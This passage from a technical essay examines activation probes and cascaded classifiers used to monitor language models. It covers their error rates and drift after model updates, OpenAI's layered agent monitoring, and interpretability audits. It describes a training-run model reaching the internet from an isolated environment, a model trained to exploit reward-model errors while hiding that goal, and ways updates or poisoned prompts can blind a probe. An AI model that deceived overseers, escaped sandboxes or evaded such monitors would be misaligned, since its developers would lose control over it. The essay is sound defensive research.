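|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

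In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing it with a probe, which costs almost nothing, cuts the total from 27.8 to about 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of roughly 10% reduces it further to 3.5, the figure in the table.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The system with a probe had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, and discoveries came at random, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 discoveries, with a 48% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties for attackers between some of the rounds. The probe did not lower the refusal rate either. Cunningham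 and colleagues compare their 0.05% with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic had described a year earlier, but two of the systems without probes refused less often than the one with a probe. The probe clearly saved a great deal of computation, with no sign of lost protection.

### Errors that layers share

The second stage in the opening example kept 2% of the false alarms. An operator might get that figure by testing the second stage alone on ordinary harmless conversations and finding that it flags 2% of them. Multiplying 1% by 2% gives a combined false positive rate of 0.02%, or 200 false alarms per million conversations. But the correct formula is:

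P(both flag) = P(probe flags) × P(second stage flags, given that the probe flagged)

The last term equals 2% only if the two detectors' errors are independent. The second stage receives only conversations the probe flagged, and it may wrongly flag many of the harmless ones too. If it flags 20% of the probe's false alarms, 2,000 remain, precision is about 4%, and reviewers need 104 hours instead of 14.

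Two groups of users are enough to produce this tenfold difference. The rates below are invented:

| Harmless conversations | Share of the total | Probe flags | Second stage flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About computer security | 5% | 13% | 30% | 3.9% |
| About anything else | 95% | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.002% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |

The two detectors' errors are independent within each group, since 13% of 30% is 3.9%. But over all conversations, the second stage also flags a fifth of the probe's false alarms, because both detectors make more errors on security conversations. In the Gemini tests, too, the selected probe and prompted Flash both flagged harmless security questions far more often than everyday requests.

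Detectors can also share errors because they were trained on the same labels. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues analysed was trained on a text classifier's scores, so it could have copied that classifier's mistakes. Still, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. This is good evidence that the probe helps to catch attacks that text classifiers miss, but it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier flag the same innocent users, because the data contained only attempted attacks. The probe did flag harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did.

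The effect of shared errors depends on how the operator combines the safeguards. When an alarm requires two detectors to agree, the false alarms they share remain, but overlap in the attacks they catch raises recall. When an attack has to get past several safeguards, shared misses let more attacks through. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, and 10% if they all missed the same attacks. The number of safeguards a developer lists is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks get through.

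Operators can easily measure shared false alarms by running the second stage on 100 of the probe's false alarms. The second stage will also flag about 2 of them if the optimistic figure is right and about 20 if the pessimistic one is. Shared misses are harder to find because they raise no alarm at either stage, so operators have to attack the whole system, as Anthropic paid people to do.

An operator who fits the detectors' weights from data needs cases that the detectors were not trained on. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised its training data looks better than it is and gets too much weight. Gao fitted the combined monitors on predictions for such cases. In their offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data itself, which inflates the combination's measured performance, though equal weights did almost as well.

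### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI published an outline of its internal monitoring on 29 October 2026. The design extends the cascade to four layers, numbered 0 to 3, backed up by people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes it in detail.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. A random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes on to the next layer. A sample like this is good at revealing common failures but often misses rare ones. In the example of a million conversations, the monitor misses 10 harmful ones, and a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including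 any of them.

Two kinds of activity skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which OpenAI's most advanced models attempt tasks and receive rewards, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes miss too much, or that they would flag so much of this activity that screening it would save nothing. Either way, the activity gets more expensive scrutiny than it would if the probes screened it first.

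Layer 1 is a language model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For activity that skips the probes, this review runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space.

Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the rest of the transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to examine evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need someone to step in, and for behaviour that only merits research. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcripts with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, before it alerts a person. The later layers are more accurate partly because they have more evidence, so they are less likely to repeat the earlier layers' mistakes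 than a second classifier reading the same text would be.

This takes much more computing power than screening chats. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Anthropic had reported 23% for its earlier classifiers. If the oldest system in the table above used about the same share, the one with a probe adds less than 1%. The two companies' systems do different work, however, since Anthropic's classifiers judge one exchange at a time for one type of dangerous content, while OpenAI's investigators reconstruct what an agent did over a long task.

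In September a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. NDTV Profit reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This detection happened during a real incident, while OpenAI's replay of the July attack on Hugging Face was a simulation. The monitoring may not have used activations, though, because the design OpenAI described a month later doesn't include probes for frontier training runs.

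### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm can lead to anything from a log entry to a halted training run. The table lists six responses and the evidence each one needs.

| Response | What the evidence has to support | Who decides | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the score | The score carries some information | Software | Storage, and a record about an innocent user |
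| Sample for study | Alarms of this kind are worth understanding as a group | The monitoring team | Some staff time, and a stranger reading the chat |
| Send to review | Enough alarms are correct for reviewers to stay attentive | Software, under a rule the team has set | Three minutes of a reviewer's time |
| Restrict a permission | The agent could do damage with it and can continue without it | Software or a reviewer | A slower or unfinished task |
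| Block a reply | This reply is probably harmful, or would do great harm if it were | Software, with a threshold tested on whole conversations | A user who gets no answer |
| Pause the activity | Serious damage may be under way | Staff on call, or software in critical cases | Lost work for everyone who depends on it |

Precision determines how many harmless conversations an operator would block for each harmful one. If the operator blocked every conversation that the probe flagged, the number would be 111. Adding a second stage would reduce it to 2.3 if the two stages' errors were independent, but only to 23 if the second stage shared the probe's errors. Blocking 23 harmless conversations to stop one makes sense if that one is a request for help with a biological weapon, but not if it is an attempt to get an undeserved refund. Closing an account requires more evidence than any of these figures,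 because they describe conversations rather than the person who holds the account.

Whether the operator can undo an action also matters. Staff can resume a paused training run, but they can't withdraw an answer that a user has already read. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alarms reflects this. When the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default is reasonable when a delay uses up computing time and the alternative may be an intrusion into somebody else's systems, but it would make a customer-service assistant unusable.

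For selected outside customers, flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's own reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Instead, where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and businesses can have alerts sent to their security staff. User review works well when an agent has exceeded its user's instructions, since the user knows what those were, but it doesn't protect against a user who wanted the harmful result.

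Alarms that are too unreliable to act on individually can still be useful when counted together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags throughout training and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify it. If a monitor raises false alarms at a steady rate, a sudden rise in the total means something has changed, even if nobody can tell which alarms are correct.

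#### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who sees only "0.93" will probably take it for a 93% chance of harm. The screen should instead show how often past alarms at that level were correct, along with the words where the score rose and enough of the surrounding conversation to judge them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a message that the probe classed as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". A reviewer who could see that the whole score came from one word would know what to check.

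If a language model has already reviewed the case, the screen should also show its written reasons and the evidence it used, so that the human reviewer can check those reasons. For a false refund date, that evidence is the ledger, and for an agent, it is the record of what its tools did. The reviewer also needs the instructions given to the model under review, because somebody may have asked for an action that looks unauthorised.

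Staff who see 23 false alarms for every correct one are likely to start dismissing them by habit, as Axelsson expected of security staff in 1999. An operator can test for this by adding known harmful cases to the queue unannounced and measuring the share that reviewers catch. This share is the reviewers' recall, and the operator should include it in any estimate for the whole system.

#### Who bears the false alarms

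The false positive rate of 0.2% is an average that hardly any user experiences. In the invented table of two groups, about 99% of the false alarms that remain after both stages fall on the 5% of conversations that concern computer security. Someone who works in that field would have one conversation in 26 wrongly blocked. If errors are independent across conversations, the chance of at least one wrongful block in twenty conversations is 55%. These users include the defenders whom a security safeguard is supposed to help. They need a way to appeal, and successful appeals give the operator the kind of labelled false alarms it needs to test the second stage.

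### When models write less of their reasoning down

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's, and it lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. Probes might make up for some of the loss because they don't need the model to write anything about its reasoning.

Researchers can estimate how much a model's written reasoning leaves out by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model follows it and whether it says so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor that read only the final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of cases, even the chain of thought did not acknowledge it. The paper proposes activation monitoring for those cases, as a third tier after monitors for the answer and the reasoning.

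Some direct evidence suggests that probes can catch such cases. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who detected from activations that a hint had changed a model's prediction even when the chain of thought didn't mention it. The paper itself studies models that do intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words, which is a harder case because those steps leave no readable reasoning. Monitors have to use the activations directly or translate them into text first.

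Hints are a favourable test for probes, however, because the researchers planted the hint, so they know when it is present and can remove it to see whether the answer changes. For deception or sabotage, the best labels often come from plans that the model wrote out, but the operator wants the probe for cases where the model writes no plan. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on specially trained models, and both scored poorly, which suggests that probes may not carry over to those cases.

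In a cascade, the text review that follows the probe removes most of the false alarms, but it also dismisses correct alarms when an agent misbehaves without writing anything revealing. These are the cases for which the operator wanted a probe, and to catch them the operator has to let high probe scores bypass the text review. The upper threshold in Google DeepMind's cascade does this, and the weighted sum in Anthropic's does so in part. Both also let through more false alarms that a reviewer can't resolve by reading, so the operator should respond in a way that does little harm if the alarm is wrong, such as by restricting a permission or running the task again under closer observation.

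Developers could measure how far probes make up for a missing chain of thought by comparing a text monitor with and without access to activations. They would run the comparison at the same false alarm limit, first with the chain of thought visible and then with it hidden. The labels for the test cases would come from something other than the chain of thought, such as planted hints or records of what an agent did. Gao's audit covers the comparison with the chain of thought visible, but only for models too small to tell us much about Astra. An agent's tool calls and network traffic stay visible however little it writes, so monitors that check them don't depend on how well probes make up for missing reasoning.

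## Keeping the monitor valid after deployment

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. Developers keep changing their models by training them further, releasing new versions or compressing them to cut costs. After a change, the same request produces different activations. The probe still returns a score for every request, so the operator cannot tell from its output that the error rates measured before launch may no longer apply.

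### How an update moves the error rates

A linear probe's raw score, before σ, is w · x + b. If an update changes a request's activation from x to x + d, the score changes by w · d. When d is similar for all requests, all the scores shift by about the same amount. Harmful requests still outscore harmless ones as often as before, so the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold no longer matches the shifted scores.

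Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group of requests, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens at that threshold when an update changes every score in the same way.

| Change to every score | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
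|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.98 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.98 |

In a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, adding 0.5 to every score raises false alarms from about 10,000 to 34,000, which reviewers would notice within a day. Subtracting 0.5 cuts false alarms to about 2,400, which looks like an improvement, but it also raises the number of missed harmful conversations from 25 to 43.

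An update can also change the order of the scores, and then no threshold restores the old performance. An operator therefore has to check separately whether the order has changed and whether the threshold still gives the intended error rates.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), published in June, mainly addresses the order. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways and ran the old probes on them. The changes included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The operator can keep these weights separate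 or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model that is already quantised.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of tests | None |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How much the updates damaged the probes also depended on the property each probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests, and 8% for distinguishing unsafe text from text that only sounds unsafe. Two of the seven fine-tunes taught the model to rewrite text without personal data, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

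The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed, since probes that Duan retrained on them regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same texts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though success only required recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC back above 0.70.

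These results come from two fairly small models, and each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples. Those are enough to estimate AUROC but far too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Duan also didn't report the false positive rate that the old thresholds would have produced after an update.

### Released updates

In November, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how frozen probes perform after a model update, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They tested 16 updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total.

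Nine of the 18 tests mostly involved replacing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine covered later releases and successive stages of training. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table gives six of the results.

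| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, between two training stages | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
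| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier of 17.4 is slightly higher than their ratio because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits. The AUROC fell by only 0.006, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. By Duan's criteria, none of these probes would have needed attention, not even the one in the last row that lost half its recall.

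Shire and Kim then checked whether a shift and a stretch explain the changes. They took the harmless scores from before each update, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and spread, and counted how many crossed the threshold. In the second group of updates, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of 63 tests, compared with 73% when they only shifted the scores. Among the 22 tests where the rate had really moved, the result was that close in 77% with both adjustments and 41% with the shift alone, so the shift alone often doesn't explain the change.

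Updates meant to make a model safer may disturb a safety probe the most. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a safety dataset and, separately, on general instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the probe's false positive rate ended up more than five times as far from its target after safety fine-tuning as after general fine-tuning. The activations had moved almost at right angles to the probe's weights, but so far that the small component along the weights was enough to shift the rate. The error was larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. Each fine-tune was run only once, so the pattern needs confirming, but even a brief update warrants a re-test.

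A monitor's average performance can also hide a problem with hard cases. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false positive rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on ordinary harmless prompts and by a factor of 2.2 on safe prompts that sound unsafe.

Internal similarity between the old and new models is not enough to justify skipping the re-test. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, but the false positive rate still tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found no clear relation between how far a safety direction had rotated and how much the probe's AUROC changed. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) warns that even a cosine similarity of 0.996 between a direction before and after quantisation may not show that the direction was preserved.

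It is harder to say which updates are dangerous, because the two groups in Shire and Kim's study differed in more than the type of update. In the first group, for example, the models read raw text without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. In a variant of the second group where the probe read only the last token, three updates at least halved the false positive rate and none doubled it. That variant also used newly chosen layers, so the choice of token alone may not explain the difference. An operator can't predict from these results whether an update will raise or lower a given monitor's false positive rate.

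### The same weights on different settings

The activations can change even when the weights don't, because computers round every intermediate result and so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. The batch size (the number of requests a server processes together) can change this order, and the number format determines how coarse the rounding is.

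In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether this affects probes. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats (one 32-bit and two 16-bit). Khatri trained 768 probes on sentiment and spam, each under one configuration, and compared individual verdicts between configurations.

When the probe read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, but 2.8% changed by the twentieth token of the model's reply. Nearly all of these changes came from replies whose text had diverged because a rounding difference led the model to choose a different, almost equally likely word. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the text differed and in about 0.15% of those where it was the same. In bfloat16, the coarser of the 16-bit formats, changing the batch size produced different tokens in a quarter of the runs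 by token 20. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

Changes in one direction almost exactly balanced those in the other, so accuracy at token 20 moved by only 0.31 percentage points. Rounding therefore threatens the overall error rates much less than a model update does. It matters more when somebody has to reproduce a particular alarm, because rerunning the conversation may produce a different reply. Khatri suggests using server software whose results don't depend on batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

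One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in the 16-bit format float16, failed completely. The model's activations were too large for the format, and 80% of the stored results were "not a number" (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold always returns false, so a monitor that simply flags scores above a threshold would never flag a request whose score was NaN.

Khatri's tasks were easy, and the batches were small for a commercial service. A safety probe with a 1% false positive rate would probably be more sensitive. But Shire and Kim tested such a probe with the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU, and the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

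### Moving a monitor to a different model

When a developer replaces a model with an unrelated one, the old weights w are usually meaningless. The new activations may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, each position means something different. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to get around this problem in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

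Their method describes a request by its distance from a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Two models can both calculate how close a request is to each of the same 300 texts, even if one uses lists twice as long as the other. For request q and anchor a, the distance is an angle:

distance = arccos( g(q) · g(a) / (‖g(q)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

Here g joins the activations from all layers into one list, so nobody has to match the layers of one model to those of another. A probe trained on one model's 300 distances can then run unchanged on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors need no labels.

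Bakker and Louizos tested this on six models with probes that detect unsafe replies. On two datasets, probes trained and tested on the same model had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875, while anchored probes transferred between models reached 0.864 and 0.836. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same length. The anchored probes also lost less performance than ordinary ones when the team fine-tuned or quantised two Qwen2.5 models.

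The method doesn't work everywhere, and an operator without labels can't tell where it has failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original pool, the two AUROCs for unsafe replies fell to 0.575 and 0.669, though the first is very uncertain because so few of the replies were unsafe. On the same model, a transferred probe for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored 0.524, close to guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the model's internal signals did contain information about correctness that the transferred probe missed.

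Recall at a 10% false positive rate fell further than AUROC did, and many operators need a rate well below 10%. For now, a transferred probe could serve as a temporary monitor or a starting point. The operator still needs harmless cases from the new model to set a threshold, and labelled harmful cases to test whether the probe works.

### A maintenance procedure

These studies support a re-test after every change to the model, with the effort depending on the change:

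| Change | Re-test |
|---|---|
| New model version, or any fine-tuning | Full test before the change goes live |
| New message formatting or standing instructions | Full test before the change goes live |
| Quantisation | Stored harmless prompts and a small harmful set, then a full test if either result has moved |
| New hardware, batch size or number format | Stored prompts, compared verdict by verdict, and a check that every score is a number |
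| New product, language or much longer inputs | Full test with cases from the new traffic |
| Unexplained rise or fall in alarms | Full test |

The table includes a row for new traffic because a monitor can also fail when the model has not changed, as the Gemini probes did on long inputs. Monitors that use SAE features need re-testing too. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that features remain relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution changes, so a threshold on a feature's strength could be just as wrong as one on a probe's score. Rakuten's arrangement avoids part of the problem because it uses activations from a separate small model, which stay the same for a given text when the main model changes.

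The quickest check is to run trusted harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim did this with the prompts originally used to set the threshold. The count identified 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC, and it raised a false warning in 11% of the other cases. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't apply to the new model.

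Testing on more prompts makes it easier to tell a real change in the false positive rate from chance. With 1,000 fresh prompts and a false positive rate of 1%, the operator should expect 10 alarms, or 20 if the rate has doubled. Investigating at 15 or more alarms would give a false warning about 8% of the time and miss a doubling about 10% of the time. With 5,000 prompts and a threshold of 75 alarms, both risks are below 1%. Alarms on hard harmless prompts need a separate count, because the Phi-3 update would have passed a test on ordinary prompts alone.

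To check recall, the operator also needs a stored set of labelled harmful cases, with enough in each category to detect a fall in recall in any one of them. Shire and Kim found that someone who controlled an update could make a probe miss much of one category of harm while the AUROC and the harmless-prompt check both looked normal. A check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected every such case, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

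If the false positive rate has changed but harmful cases still score well above harmless ones, resetting the threshold is enough. In the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group, resetting it on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. An operator who wants a certified limit still needs the safety margin described earlier for a new monitor. Resetting the threshold may not restore the old recall. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, recall at the new threshold was 35%, down from 40% before the update.

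The stored prompts also have to be free of attacks. With a 1% limit, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts determine the threshold, so a few mislabelled attacks can raise it a lot. When 1% of the stored prompts were high-scoring harmful ones, the reset monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Few people should be able to edit the set, and someone should read its highest-scoring prompts before each reset.

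If recall at the new threshold is clearly worse, the operator should retrain the probe. Duan recommends trying the label-free map first, but the operator would still have to reset the threshold after applying it and then check recall again. When Shire and Kim applied such maps, one common type left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13.

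Retraining takes little work if the probe detects something about the input, because a harmful request stays harmful whichever model receives it. The builders can keep the old labels and only have to run the old texts through the new model. A probe that detects something about the model's own behaviour needs new labels. The online shop's labelled chats contain the old assistant's false refund statements, but the new assistant may make different mistakes. The shop therefore has to collect new chats and check them against its ledger.

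After each re-test, the operator should record:

- the exact versions of the model, probe and message formatting, with the hardware, batch settings and number format
- the threshold, the rule that produced it, and the version of the stored prompts
- the number of cases and alarms in each group, including the hard cases and each category of harm
- the decision, who made it, and when the monitor ran without a valid test

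If several products act on the same score, resetting the threshold in each of them is error-prone. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes how the developer of a security classifier can instead convert raw scores into false positive rates at each release, using only harmless cases. A product that acts at a 1% false positive rate can then keep that threshold when the corresponding raw score changes.

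Ideally, the new model doesn't go live until the re-test is finished. If it has to go live sooner, for instance because the update fixes a security flaw, other safeguards have to cover the interval. The operator can send all traffic to the text classifier normally used as the second stage. If the probe used to pass on 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, the second stage then has about eighteen times as much work, which is practical for a few days at most. A classifier that reads the model's replies also needs its own check, since a new model may write differently. Until the re-test is complete, software shouldn't block anyone on the probe's score alone. The operator can also keep conversations from the interval, as far as its privacy rules allow, and rescore them once the monitor is valid.

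### Estimating misses in live use

To estimate how many harmful conversations the monitor misses in real traffic, the operator has to review a random sample of those the monitor did not flag. If reviewers examine a fraction f of the unflagged conversations and find k harmful ones, the estimated number of misses is k/f.

In the example of a million conversations, the monitor caught 90 of 100 harmful ones and missed 10. A 5% sample of the unflagged conversations contains about 49,500, and on average half of one miss. The chance that it contains none is:

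(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The operator finds no misses 60% of the time and estimates recall at 100%. About 32% of the time, it finds exactly one miss, scales it up to 20 misses, and estimates recall at 90 out of 110, or 82%. No sample can give the true recall of 90%, though the estimated number of misses is right on average.

A clean sample rules out very large failures. If the monitor had missed 58 harmful conversations, a 5% sample would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than about 58, which means a recall of at least 61%, but the sample doesn't show that the monitor misses almost nothing.

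These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. At three minutes per conversation, people would need nearly 2,500 hours to read the sample, so in practice a language model has to do most of the reading, as in OpenAI's system. If that model correctly identifies only 70% of the harmful conversations it reads, the chance of finding none rises from 60% to 70%. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, people have to check about 50 false alarms per sample, and on average they find one harmful conversation that the monitor missed in every three samples.

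Sampling results become more informative as they accumulate. If the service handles a million conversations a month and the monitor misses 10 that it should have flagged, the chance that a 5% monthly sample finds none of them in a year is about 0.2%. But the months can be combined only if the monitor's error rates stayed the same. After an update that changes the scores, earlier samples can't be used to estimate the current monitor's error rates.

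The operator can also sample some conversations more heavily than others. Suppose that eight of the ten misses scored just below the threshold, among the top 2% of unflagged conversations. Reviewing all of that 2% and a random 3% of the rest would take about as much work as a uniform 5% sample and would find all eight. To estimate the total, the operator counts each miss from the 3% sample as about 33 and each miss from the top 2% as one. The random sample is still necessary because the top 2% won't include attacks that the probe scores far below the threshold.

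## Using internal evidence in the decision to release a model

An investigation before release can find problems nobody has thought of, because the investigators can change the question as they learn more. Reading the model's activations gives them a hypothesis, which they have to confirm by other means. A live monitor needs a target, labelled cases and a threshold before it can run, so an operator can build one only for a problem someone has already thought of.

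Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looks like a lie about what the tool had returned. Natural-language descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later copied its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead anyone.

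They then drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This is good evidence of where the 491 came from, but much weaker evidence of whether the model meant to mislead the user, for the same reasons that deception is hard to label.

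### The auditing game of 2025

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic had practised this kind of investigation on a model with a known defect. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers by imitating human judgement. One group of researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours, the group could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores from reward models, a goal they also trained it never to admit.

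Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, with varying levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one that was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic's researchers then found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same prompt, without using the model's activations. The team's result therefore doesn't show that the SAE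 had extracted something the model knew and was hiding, as it first seemed to.

SAE features did better when the researchers started from an odd behaviour and looked for its cause. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text turns up only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and turning these features up and down showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

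Access to the training data still explains most of the teams' success. Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. Later work by Bricken and colleagues, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, supports this. Automated investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. There may be no small set of documents that explains a real defect. Anthropic also warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and said at the time that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

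### Turning activations into text and back

The descriptions in the arithmetic case came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. In an NLA, one copy of the model describes an activation and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that description. The first copy receives the activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The second copy runs only up to the layer that h came from and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ. The two copies are trained at the same time, the first with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖² and the second to rebuild h from the first copy's descriptions.

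Training has to start from summaries because the first copy has never been given an activation in place of a word and would otherwise produce nonsense. To get the summaries, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read a passage and say what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, and they admit that the question is leading. Because the first copy learned its style from these guesses, its descriptions will tend to sound like plausible thoughts whether or not they are accurate.

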